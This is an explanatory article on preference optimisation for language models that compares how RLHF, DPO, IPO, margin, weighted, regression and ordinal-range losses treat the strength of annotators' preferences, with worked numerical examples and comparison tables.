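# Ordinal and Cardinal Feedback in Preference Optimisation: What the Strength of a Preference Adds and What It Costs

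## What preference labels record and how models learn from them

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust a model towards responses that people prefer. It comes after pretraining on a large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. An annotator reads a prompt with two candidate responses and marks the better one. Training on many thousands of these labels makes responses like the preferred ones more probable. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used simplification of it.

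Suppose an annotator compares two pairs of responses. In the first pair, which answers a medical question, the preferred response corrects dangerous advice in the other. In the second pair, the preferred response corrects a spelling mistake. The dataset records both judgements identically, as one win each. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use a similar contrast in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to argue that developers collect the wrong sort of label, because a list of wins does not show which correction matters more.

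Whitfill and Slocum criticise ordinal feedback, in which a label records only which response the annotator prefers or how the annotator ranks several. Cardinal feedback also records preference strength, meaning how much better the annotator judges the preferred response to be. They require that an improvement of 5 be worth the same as five improvements of 1.

### From a bare choice to a price

A binary choice, the simplest ordinal label, records which of two responses was preferred, but not by how much or whether either was good. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, point out that the label is the same whether both responses are good, both are poor, or one is good and the other poor. A developer might nevertheless want the model to imitate both responses when both are good and avoid both when both are poor.

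Ranking several responses gives more ordinal information per prompt than comparing two. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank between four and nine responses at a time to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. They split each ranking into all the pairs it implies, which gives six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. A ranking also constrains distances a little. If A beats B and B beats C, the gap between A and C must be larger than the gap between A and B. But a ranking doesn't give the ratio between those gaps or show how a gap on one prompt compares with a gap on another.

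Some developers also ask annotators to grade the strength of their preference. The annotators in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its open chat models, first made a forced choice and then marked their chosen response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Other developers ask annotators to score each response separately, often from 1 to 5. The rating gap is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, so scores of 5 and 2 give a gap of 3.

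Grades and scores look cardinal, and developers often do arithmetic on them, but equal steps on a rating scale need not be equal steps in value. Suppose the annotator gives 1 to the dangerous medical answer, 4 to a safe and complete one, and 5 to the same answer with better prose. Removing the dangerous advice raises the score by three points and improving the prose raises it by one, but the first change is worth more than three times the second. The scale also has a ceiling. If correcting the spelling earns one point, correcting the medical advice can earn at most four. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, the medical correction is worth 100 and a minor improvement 0.2, a ratio of 500 to 1, which no five-point scale with equal steps can represent.

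Grades such as "slightly better" have the same problem. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats them as ordered ranges of the difference in reward between two responses, with unknown boundaries. For example, "slightly better" might cover differences from 0.2 to 0.6, "better" those from 0.6 to 2, and "significantly better" everything above 2. These ranges have unequal widths, and the top one has no upper limit, so differences of 3 and 300 receive the same label. On this view, a graded comparison is still ordinal feedback, but with more categories. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) numbers the grades 1, 2, 3 and so on by default, which spaces them equally. That spacing is the modeller's choice, since the annotators supplied only the order.

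Whitfill and Slocum ask annotators for their willingness to pay, the amount of money that an improved response is worth to them. Because a dollar is the same unit on every prompt, these amounts can be added and compared across prompts. This assumes that a dollar has the same value to the annotator whatever else they have paid for, which economists call quasi-linear utility. It also assumes that annotators can report the amounts accurately, even though they never had to pay them.

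### The reward model and the Bradley–Terry formula

RLHF uses preference labels to train a reward model, then uses the reward model's scores to train the language model. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers usually build it from a language model. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, removed the output layer that predicts the next word and trained the remaining network to produce a single score. Annotators did not supply these scores, so training the reward model requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices.

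The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, it sets

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its input here is the reward gap, the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. When the gap is zero, $\sigma$ equals 0.5, so the two responses are equally likely to be preferred.

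Inverting the formula converts a choice frequency into a reward gap, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 75% of choices go to one response, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is about 1.1. At 95% the odds are 19 to 1 and the gap is about 2.9, and at 99% the gap is about 4.6. By this formula, the lead of a response that wins 95% of the time is about 2.7 times as large as that of one that wins 75% of the time. These magnitudes come from how often annotators chose each response and from the assumed shape of the curve, since no annotator reported the size of a preference.

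Training finds these values by minimising a loss, a number that falls as the model fits the labels better. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on a single pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 at a gap of zero, 0.29 at a gap of 1.1 and 0.05 at a gap of 2.9, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, but by less and less. If 100 people judge one pair and 75 choose the first response, their choices push the gap up and the other 25 push it down. The total loss is lowest at a gap of 1.1, where $\sigma$ of the gap equals 0.75.

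Real datasets seldom contain 100 judgements of one pair. Khorasani and colleagues note that many have a single comparison per prompt. One comparison alone cannot determine the size of the reward gap, because its loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. The gap stays finite because training on other pairs also changes the network's shared weights, and because training stops after a set number of steps. The fitted reward for the medical pair therefore depends heavily on annotators' choices between responses in pairs that the network represents as similar.

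Llama 2's results give some support to the idea that people choose more consistently when their preference is stronger. Its helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators' choice on 80.7% of helpfulness test pairs marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% of those marked "slightly better" and 54.7% of the rest, compared with 50% for guessing. The annotators also agreed more with one another on the clearer pairs. However, how often people choose a response doesn't measure how much the difference matters, since nearly everyone would also choose a response with its spelling corrected.

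The formula predicts choices from the gaps between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. In this formula, only gaps between responses to the same prompt have meaning, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another.

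The unit of a reward gap is also uncertain. If some prompts produce noisier judgements than others, we can recover only the gap divided by the noise from choice frequencies. A gap of 1 with ordinary noise and a gap of 2 with twice that noise both predict that labellers will choose the better response 73% of the time. Khorasani and colleagues show that multiplying a prompt's rewards and its noise by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged, so binary choices alone cannot separate the size of the gap from the noise. The usual Bradley–Terry loss removes this ambiguity by assuming equal noise on every prompt.

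The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings, and the two are the same when there are only two responses. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response in the whole set, then of the best of those left, and so on. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the Starling models as an example of training on a Plackett–Luce loss.

### From a reward to a changed language model

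Once the reward model exists, RLHF trains the language model to produce responses with high reward. Unrestrained, this goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the model in training, $\pi$, for moving away from it:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

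The first term is the average reward of the responses that $\pi$ produces. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities under $\pi$ differ from those under the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises that difference. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the model could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

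This objective has an exact solution, in which the best model gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here the size of the reward gap starts to matter. With $\beta = 1$, a gap of 1.1 multiplies the reference model's odds of producing the better response rather than the worse one by 3, and a gap of 2.9 multiplies them by 19. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factors are 9 and 361. So RLHF uses magnitudes heavily even when every label recorded only which response was preferred.

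DPO reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula above and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. It is very expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. What remains is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability of a response. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

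$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Minimising it raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. A weight scales each pair's gradient, and it equals $\sigma$ applied to the rejected response's implicit reward minus the preferred one's. At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, including the medical pair and the spelling pair. When the preferred response's implicit reward exceeds the rejected one's by 1.1, the weight is 0.25, and when the gap is 2.9, it is 0.05. The weight depends on how well the model already fits the label, not on how much the annotator cared about the choice.

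### Three meanings of "cardinal"

The word "cardinal" can describe the label, the loss function or the learned reward, and any one of these can be cardinal without the others. A label is cardinal if the annotator meant its size. A loss is cardinal in form if it pulls the reward gap towards a particular number, as in ordinary regression. A learned reward is always a number, so it has a size whatever the labels were, but that size may come from the model's assumptions.

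IPO, or identity preference optimisation, is a relative of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. In the form that Viano and colleagues give, the loss is lowest when the difference between the two log ratios equals $1/(2\beta)$, which is an implicit reward gap of one half. This target is the same for every pair, and the label is still a binary choice. If many people judged the same pair, the squared loss would settle at an implicit gap of 0.25 for a 75% majority and 0.45 for a 95% majority. The larger gap is 1.8 times the smaller, compared with 2.7 times under Bradley–Terry, so the same choices produce different relative gaps under different losses.

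REBEL, a method from Gao and colleagues, gives each pair its own target, which it takes from a reward model. Whitfill and Slocum use the same squared loss with the annotator's price as the target. They say the two methods differ only in their data, because REBEL's reward model learned its magnitudes from ordinal choices through Bradley–Terry.

| Method | What the annotator gives | Reward gap that minimises the loss on one pair | Where the size of the gap comes from |
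|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with Bradley–Terry loss | A choice | As large as possible | Choice frequencies and the logistic curve |
| DPO | A choice | As large as possible | Choice frequencies and the logistic curve |
| IPO | A choice | One half, for every pair | A constant, reduced where annotators disagree |
| REBEL | A choice, used to train a reward model | The reward model's gap | The reward model's Bradley–Terry fit |
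| Whitfill and Slocum's method | A price | The stated price | The annotator |

The opposite mismatch also occurs when annotators report strength and training discards it. According to Lambert, developers most commonly reduce grades and scores to a chosen and a rejected response, and no way of using the magnitude has become standard. For the Llama 2 reward models, Meta also started with a loss on binary pairs, then modified it to account for the four grades.

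Two learned reward gaps for the same pair of responses can point in opposite directions. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) gives an example with one correct and one wrong answer, in which both gaps came from models rather than people. An external reward model scored the wrong answer higher, so the dataset labelled it as preferred. The language model's own implicit reward was −3.4 for the correct answer and −8.9 for the wrong one, a gap of 5.5 in favour of the correct answer.

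## How preference strength enters a training objective

At the start of training, DPO gives a correction to medical advice the same weight as a correction to spelling. To use recorded preference strength, developers must change the loss. They can require a wider reward gap for stronger preferences, set a numerical target for the gap, give more weight to pairs with stronger preferences, or model how annotators choose between grades.

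Suppose an annotator gives the spelling pair a strength of 1 and the medical pair a strength of 5. Partway through training, the model's implicit reward gap is 0.5 in favour of the preferred response on both pairs. Let $d$ be this gap, $s$ the strength and $L$ the loss on the pair. The push on a pair is $-\partial L/\partial d$, the rate at which its loss falls as the gap widens. A positive push widens the gap and a negative one narrows it, ignoring the effects of other pairs on the shared weights.

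The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the gap. Its push, the size of the gradient with respect to $d$, is $\sigma(-d)$, which is 0.38 at a gap of 0.5. Both pairs receive this push because the formula does not include the preference strength $s$. The learning rate multiplies every push by the same factor, so the ratio of the two pairs' pushes matters more than the size of either one.

### Margins

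Meta used an early margin loss for the reward models in *Llama 2*. It subtracts a number $m$, which depends on the annotator's grade, from the reward gap:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big).$$

In one version that Afsharrad and colleagues describe, $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest grade. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) applied the same idea to DPO. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(d-m)$, and the push is $\sigma(m-d)$. If the margin equals the strength, the push is 0.62 for the spelling pair and 0.99 for the medical pair.

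Amini and colleagues derive this loss by assuming that the annotator picks the response with the higher reward after independent random noise is added to each. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. This assumption gives the Bradley–Terry formula, and it also implies that the preferred response's noisy reward is higher by more than $m$ with probability $\sigma(d-m)$. Training on the margin loss therefore raises the probability that the preferred response wins by at least $m$, while DPO raises the probability that it wins by any amount.

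Amini and colleagues set the margin to $\alpha f(\text{score}_w-\text{score}_l)$, where $f$ is any increasing function and $\alpha$ controls how much the scores count. With $\alpha=0$ the method is DPO. The scores can come from a program or from people. When they trained a model to write positive film reviews, they used a sentiment classifier's output, and for summaries they used human ratings.

The push from a margin cannot exceed 1. If the medical pair had a strength of 50, its push at a gap of 0.5 would be almost 1, barely more than the 0.99 it gets at a strength of 5. A larger margin mainly makes the push last longer in training, because the push falls to one half only when the gap reaches the margin.

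The push also continues after the gap has passed the margin. At a gap of 2, twice its margin, the spelling pair gets an upward push of 0.27, compared with 0.12 under DPO. So a margin widens the gaps on weak pairs too. Suppose 75 of 100 people choose the first response in a pair and 25 choose the second, and each label carries a margin of 1 in favour of that person's choice. The loss is then lowest at a gap of 1.8, compared with 1.1 without margins. Meta observed something similar in its reward models, where the margin made scores more extreme and split them into two clusters. A larger margin made the split more pronounced. Meta warned that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such a change.

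Rating DPO, which Viano and colleagues proposed in 2026, arrives at a margin by another route. They start from the RLHF objective and add the ratings to the reward, so that the model should maximise

$$r(x,y)+\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,\hat r(x,y)$$

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. Here $r$ is the reward behind the annotator's choices, $\hat r$ is the rating, and a smaller $\beta_1$ expresses more confidence in the ratings. Solving for $r$ and substituting it into the Bradley–Terry loss, as in DPO, gives

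$$-\log\sigma\!\left(d-\frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,g\right),$$

where $g$ is the rating gap. This is the loss of Amini and colleagues with a margin proportional to the rating gap, and with $\beta=\beta_1$ and $g=s$ it gives the same pushes of 0.62 and 0.99.

In the derivation, the margin means that the trained model's implicit reward should equal the reward inferred from choices plus a share of the rating. If the ratings already match the reward behind the choices, the objective counts the same reward twice and gives the solution that RLHF would reach with a weaker penalty. For example, $\beta=\beta_1=0.1$ has the same effect as $\beta=0.05$ without ratings. The rating gap is negative when the rater and the annotator disagree. With $g=-1$ and $\beta=\beta_1$, the push at an implicit reward gap of 0.5 is only 0.18, so the rating weakens the effect of a label it contradicts.

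A margin does not have to reflect the strength of a preference. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) subtracts the same margin $\gamma$ from every pair's reward gap. It uses no reference model, and its reward is the average log-probability per token. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *ξ-DPO* that $\gamma$ is hard to choose. On pairs with small reward gaps, cutting $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised one model's win rate from 3% to 49%.

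### Regression on the gap

A squared loss gives the gap $d$ a definite target. If that target is the strength $s$, the loss is $(d-s)^2$ and the push is $2(s-d)$. At a gap of 0.5, the push is 1 for the spelling pair and 9 for the medical pair. Multiplying the loss by one half would halve both pushes and keep their ratio at 1 to 9.

If training on other pairs raises the spelling pair's gap to 2, DPO still pushes the gap up, with a gradient of size 0.12. Regression pushes it down, with a gradient of size 2, because the annotator rated this improvement at only 1. Of the losses so far, only the squared loss penalises a gap for being too large.

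Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, derive this kind of loss from the equation that DPO uses to express the reward through the log ratio. They replace the reference model with $\pi_t$, the model at the start of the current round, and $\beta$ with $1/\eta$. A real network cannot satisfy the equation exactly for every response, so they minimise the squared difference between its two sides. As in DPO, comparing two responses to the same prompt removes $Z(x)$:

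$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]\right)^{2}.$$

In each round, the current model writes a response to every prompt. A second response comes either from the same model or from a fixed dataset. A reward function scores both, and the regression produces the model that becomes $\pi_t$ for the next round. The loss needs no label for the winner, since swapping the two responses changes the sign of both brackets and leaves the square unchanged. If the regression fits every pair perfectly, the new model is the exact solution of the penalised objective.

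Distilled DPO applies the same squared loss to existing preference pairs, training the implicit reward gap to match the gap from a separate reward model. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proposes it because DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinite magnitude. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less probable, provided the rejected one falls faster. In some cases even the preferred response's probability goes to zero. A finite target for the gap removes the incentive to widen it without limit. However, the squared loss also constrains only the difference, so it alone does not stop both probabilities from falling. The paper also distils from a family of reward models, in case any single one is a poor guide to people's preferences.

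Cardinal DPO, from Whitfill and Slocum, uses the annotator's willingness to pay, $w$, as the target:

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-w\right)^{2}.$$

They also describe a two-stage version, which fits a reward model to the prices by squared error and then trains the language model to maximise its average reward. In the one-stage version, $\beta$ determines how much a given price changes the model's probabilities. Reaching a target of $w$ multiplies the reference model's odds of the better response over the worse one by $e^{w/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, a price of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a price of 5 multiplies them by 148. With $\beta=0.1$, a price of 1 requires a factor of about 22,000. Developers therefore have to choose the units of $w$ and the value of $\beta$ together. Whitfill and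 Slocum divide each annotator's prices by their standard deviation, which keeps the ratios between one person's prices but no longer measures them in dollars.

IPO belongs to this family, although it uses only binary choices. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two log ratios, so that $d=\beta\Delta$. The IPO loss is $(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, and multiplying it by the constant $\beta^2$ gives

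$$\beta^2\left(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2=\left(d-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

This is the Cardinal DPO loss with $w=\frac12$ on every pair. In the running example both gaps already equal 0.5, so IPO pushes neither pair. If the spelling pair's gap grew to 2, IPO would push it back by 3, which is harder than Cardinal DPO would. IPO would also push the medical pair back by 3 if its gap grew to 2, while Cardinal DPO would still push that pair upwards.

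The squared loss follows the annotator's numbers more closely than any other loss here, which also makes it sensitive to errors in them. Its push has no upper limit. If someone mistakenly enters 50 for a spelling correction, that pair gets a push of 99 at a gap of 0.5, as much as 99 correctly labelled spelling pairs combined. Under a margin loss, the same mistake produces a push of 1.

Pushing a gap back also makes sense only if its target means something. IPO's constant target reflects no judgement about the pair, and a gap that exceeds it may be well deserved. Fan and colleagues point out that pulling such a pair back lowers the preferred response's reward and raises the rejected one's. Their method, ξ-DPO, keeps a constant target and makes the regression almost one-sided. It first replaces the reward gap with a ratio. If $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the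 two responses, the loss is

$$\left[\text{LeakyReLU}\!\left(\xi-\frac{a_w-a_l}{|a_w+a_l|}\right)\right]^2.$$

The ratio lies between −1 and 1; with $a_w=-0.8$ and $a_l=-1.2$, for instance, it is 0.2. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. If that constant is 0.01, the loss pulls a pair above the target down 10,000 times more weakly than it pushes a pair equally far below the target up. Fan and colleagues choose $\xi$ from the ratios that the model gives before training, typically at the 90th to 95th percentile when the pairs have small gaps. Like IPO, ξ-DPO therefore uses no information about how strongly annotators preferred one response to the other.

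### Weights

Another option is to keep the DPO or Bradley–Terry loss and multiply it by the strength. Afsharrad and colleagues report that the developers of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset from Nvidia, weighted their reward-model loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the annotator's grade. With $s$ as the weight, the push is $s\,\sigma(-d)$, which is 0.38 for the spelling pair and 1.89 for the medical pair. This has the same effect on the total loss as including the medical pair in the dataset five times.

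A weight doesn't set a target for the gap. If 75 of 100 people prefer the first response and all 100 labels carry a weight of 5, the loss is still lowest at a gap of 1.1. Weights matter when people disagree about a pair or when the network cannot fit every pair at once. When the labels agree and the network can fit them all, the weighted loss keeps widening every gap, as DPO does.

When people disagree, the way a loss treats strength can change which response it favours. Suppose that 75 people prefer the first response with strength 1, while 25 prefer the second with strength 5. DPO ignores the strengths and settles at a gap of 1.1 in favour of the first response. Weighting gives the first response 75 units of support and the second 125, so the loss is lowest at $\ln(75/125)=-0.5$, in favour of the second. Regression settles at the average of 75 targets of +1 and 25 targets of −5, which is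 also −0.5. With each person's strength as a margin, however, the gap settles at 1.7 in favour of the first response. Because each label's push is capped, the 25 strong opinions cannot outweigh the 75 weak ones, and the margins on the 75 labels widen the majority's lead. A developer who used margins to protect an intense minority would get the opposite result in this case.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, use weights outside language modelling. They train networks to solve problems such as choosing which customers to visit on a limited route, where a program can calculate the exact value of every solution. Standard preference training would treat two solutions that differ by 0.01 in the same way as two that differ by 10. Their weight on a pair with reward difference $D$ is

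$$1+\lambda\,\frac{D}{\bar D+\epsilon},$$

where $\bar D$ is the average difference in the current training batch, $\lambda$ sets the influence of the differences, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With $\lambda=1$ and a batch that contains only the spelling and medical pairs, $\bar D$ is 3 and the weights are 1.33 and 2.67. The ratio between them is 2, although the ratio between the strengths is 5, because every pair keeps a basic weight of 1. Dividing by the batch average stops the units from mattering, but it also makes a pair's weight depend on its neighbours. In a batch with an average difference of 12, the same two pairs would have weights of 1.08 and 1.42.

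The loss Zhang and colleagues actually train on includes every pair in both directions, with a weight of 1 on the wrong direction. With weight $\omega$ on the right direction, the push is $\omega\,\sigma(-d)-\sigma(d)$, which reaches zero at $d=\ln\omega$. The weights of 1.33 and 2.67 therefore give target gaps of 0.29 and 0.98. Larger differences in value produce larger but still finite targets, which grow only with the logarithm of the weight.

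### Grades as probabilities and as ranges

The developer chooses the margins 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the weights 3, 2 and 1. Afsharrad and colleagues object that these losses do not model how an annotator arrives at a grade, so developers cannot tell from the data whether a strong preference should have twice or three times the influence of a weak one. Developers also have to choose new numbers whenever the grades change.

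Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give each grade a meaning by turning it into a probability. A label $z$ between 0 and 1 stands for the share of the population that would prefer the first response. The loss treats that share as if part of the crowd had voted each way:

$$-z\log\sigma(d)-(1-z)\log\sigma(-d).$$

The push on the gap $d$ is $z-\sigma(d)$, so training stops widening the gap once the model's predicted probability $\sigma(d)$ reaches the label $z$. If "slightly better" means 75%, the target gap is 1.1. A tie has $z=0.5$ and a target of zero, so the method can learn from pairs that binary training usually discards. Only labels of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite target. Afsharrad and colleagues report another scheme, in which Gunter and colleagues assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to four grades of preference, giving target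 gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

Liu and colleagues need to assume only that the labels for any pair average out to the true share of people who would prefer the first response. They call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd. If 80% of people would prefer the first response and annotators can answer "better", "same" or "worse", the assumption holds when 60% of labels are "better" and 40% are "same", since $0.6\times1+0.4\times0.5=0.8$. Liu and colleagues illustrate the assumption with Francis Galton's report of a contest to guess an ox's weight, in which the 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. To make the assumption more plausible for preference labels, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would agree.

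In the running example, strengths of 1 and 5 correspond to shares of 73% and 99.3%, which give the same target gaps as regression, 1 and 5. The pushes are 0.11 and 0.37, and the spelling pair's push is −0.15 at a gap of 2. The pushes always lie between −1 and 1, so a mistaken label does less damage than it does under regression. The drawback is that the labels record agreement in finer detail but still omit importance. Nearly everyone would agree with the annotator on both pairs, so the guideline calls for a label near 1 on each.

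Afsharrad and colleagues instead treat the grades as ranges of the reward gap and learn the boundaries between them. Their model, the ordered logit, is a standard tool for survey answers. If a grade covers gaps from $a$ to $b$, its probability is

$$P(\text{grade})=\sigma(b-d)-\sigma(a-d),$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Differentiating gives a push of $\sigma(b-d)-\sigma(d-a)$, which is zero at the midpoint of the range. Suppose that the spelling pair's grade covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5 and the medical pair has the top grade, which starts at 4.5. The pushes are then 0.23 and 0.98, and when the spelling pair's gap reaches 2 its push becomes −0.44.

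The top grade has no upper boundary, so its loss simplifies to $-\log\sigma(d-a)$, which is the margin loss with the lower boundary $a$ as the margin. Meta's margin therefore has a statistical justification for the strongest grade. For the weaker grades, Meta's loss lacks the upper-boundary term, which penalises gaps that are too large for the label.

Training adjusts the boundaries along with the rewards, so the developer no longer has to guess where the boundaries should be. If annotators give the top grade to many pairs with a gap near 2, the lower boundary of that grade moves down. But Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the best solution is unbounded if the model places every training pair within its correct range. Multiplying all the rewards and boundaries by the same factor above 1 then keeps every pair in its range and raises the probability the model assigns to each correct grade,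 so the loss keeps falling. They add a regularisation term to prevent this.

Afsharrad and colleagues also propose the all-threshold loss, which does not model probabilities. It adds up a logistic penalty for every boundary, so it penalises a prediction that falls three grades short more than one that falls one grade short. Their main experiments use both losses to train a reward model, but they also adapt the losses to DPO.

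### Combinations

Viano and colleagues combine choices and ratings in a third method, maximum-likelihood Rating DPO (ML-RDPO). They assume that each rating gap $g$ equals the true reward gap plus normally distributed noise with variance $V$, and that this noise is independent of the noise in the choice. Multiplying the two probabilities and taking the negative logarithm gives

$$-\log\sigma(d)+\frac{(g-d)^2}{2V}.$$

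The first term is the DPO loss, and the second is the distilled DPO loss, weighted according to how much the ratings are trusted. The push is $\sigma(-d)+(g-d)/V$. With $V=1$ and the strengths used as rating gaps, the pushes are 0.88 and 4.88. The spelling pair settles at a gap of about 1.2, slightly above its rating gap, because the DPO term also pushes the gap up. With $V=10$ the ratings count for less, so the pushes shrink to 0.43 and 0.83, and the spelling pair settles at about 2.1.

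Since the two terms are separate, the choices and ratings can come from different pairs of responses. A developer could add a small set of rated pairs to a large set of binary ones. Rating DPO cannot do this, because its margin requires a rating gap for every pair with a choice. However, it makes no assumption about how the ratings are distributed.

| Loss | Push on the gap | Spelling pair ($s=1$, $d=0.5$) | Medical pair ($s=5$, $d=0.5$) | Spelling pair at $d=2$ |
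|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\sigma(-d)$ | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Margin | $\sigma(s-d)$ | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Weight | $s\,\sigma(-d)$ | 0.38 | 1.89 | 0.12 |
| Regression on strength | $2(s-d)$ | 1 | 9 | −2 |
| IPO | $2(\tfrac12-d)$ | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Probability label | $z-\sigma(d)$ | 0.11 | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| Ordered ranges | $\sigma(b-d)-\sigma(d-a)$ | 0.23 | 0.98 | −0.44 |
| ML-RDPO, $V=1$ | $\sigma(-d)+(s-d)/V$ | 0.88 | 4.88 | −0.88 |

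All of these losses assume that one unit of reward gap means the same on every prompt. Khorasani and colleagues relax this assumption with uncertainty-normalised margin DPO, which gives each prompt a scale $q$. A prompt with a vague request, for example, might produce noisier judgements and need a larger $q$. They test two ways of combining the scale with a margin $m$:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{d}{q}-m\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{d-m}{q}\right).$$

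The formula on the left, which Khorasani and colleagues call advantage-only, divides the gap by the scale and then subtracts the margin. The formula on the right, whole-residual, subtracts the margin before dividing. Suppose the medical pair has a margin of 5 and a scale of 2. In the advantage-only loss, the margin is in noise units, so the gap must reach 10 to clear it. In the whole-residual loss, the margin is in reward units, so the gap need only reach 5, and the scale affects how sharply the push changes around that point. At a gap of 7, the advantage-only push is 0.41 and the whole-residual push is 0.13. With a scale of 1, the two losses are the same. Khorasani and colleagues do not present either loss as a model of how annotators choose grades, since winning by more than $m$ is a different event from receiving a particular grade.

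Learning the scale is difficult because most prompts have only one pair. Khorasani and colleagues divide the prompts into five groups and train five pilot models, each on four groups. They record each pair's implicit reward gap under the pilot that did not train on it. They then train a small network to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 from features of the prompt, using the distance between the recorded gaps and the margins. They freeze this network before training the final language model.

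They also prove when the margins determine the scale in the whole-residual model, given the input to $\sigma$ for each comparison. The condition is that no set of numbers, one per response, reproduces all the margins as differences. For example, suppose that among three responses to one prompt, A beats B by a margin of 1 and B beats C by 1. If A beats C by 2, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 reproduce all three margins, and the scale remains unknown. If A beats C by 3, no set of numbers fits, and the scale is determined. A single pair never meets the condition, so the theorem does not guarantee that the fitted scale measures annotators' noise. The scale may also reflect errors in the pilot models or differences in response length. To reduce the effect of length, Khorasani and colleagues tested a version of the whole-residual loss that divides each response's log ratio by its number of tokens.

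### How later steps discard magnitude

A strength-aware loss has little effect if the rest of the pipeline discards preference strengths, which can happen before training starts. According to Liu and colleagues, annotators for Llama 3 used four grades of preference, but Meta then merged "significantly better" and "better" into one label and dropped the pairs with weaker grades.

Information about preference strength can also be lost after the reward model is trained. For the first versions of Llama 2's chat model, Meta used only rejection sampling, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and learns to imitate the one with the highest reward. Training treats that response the same way whether its reward is 0.1 or 10 above the next highest. The margin in the reward-model loss could therefore affect the language model only by changing which response ranked first.

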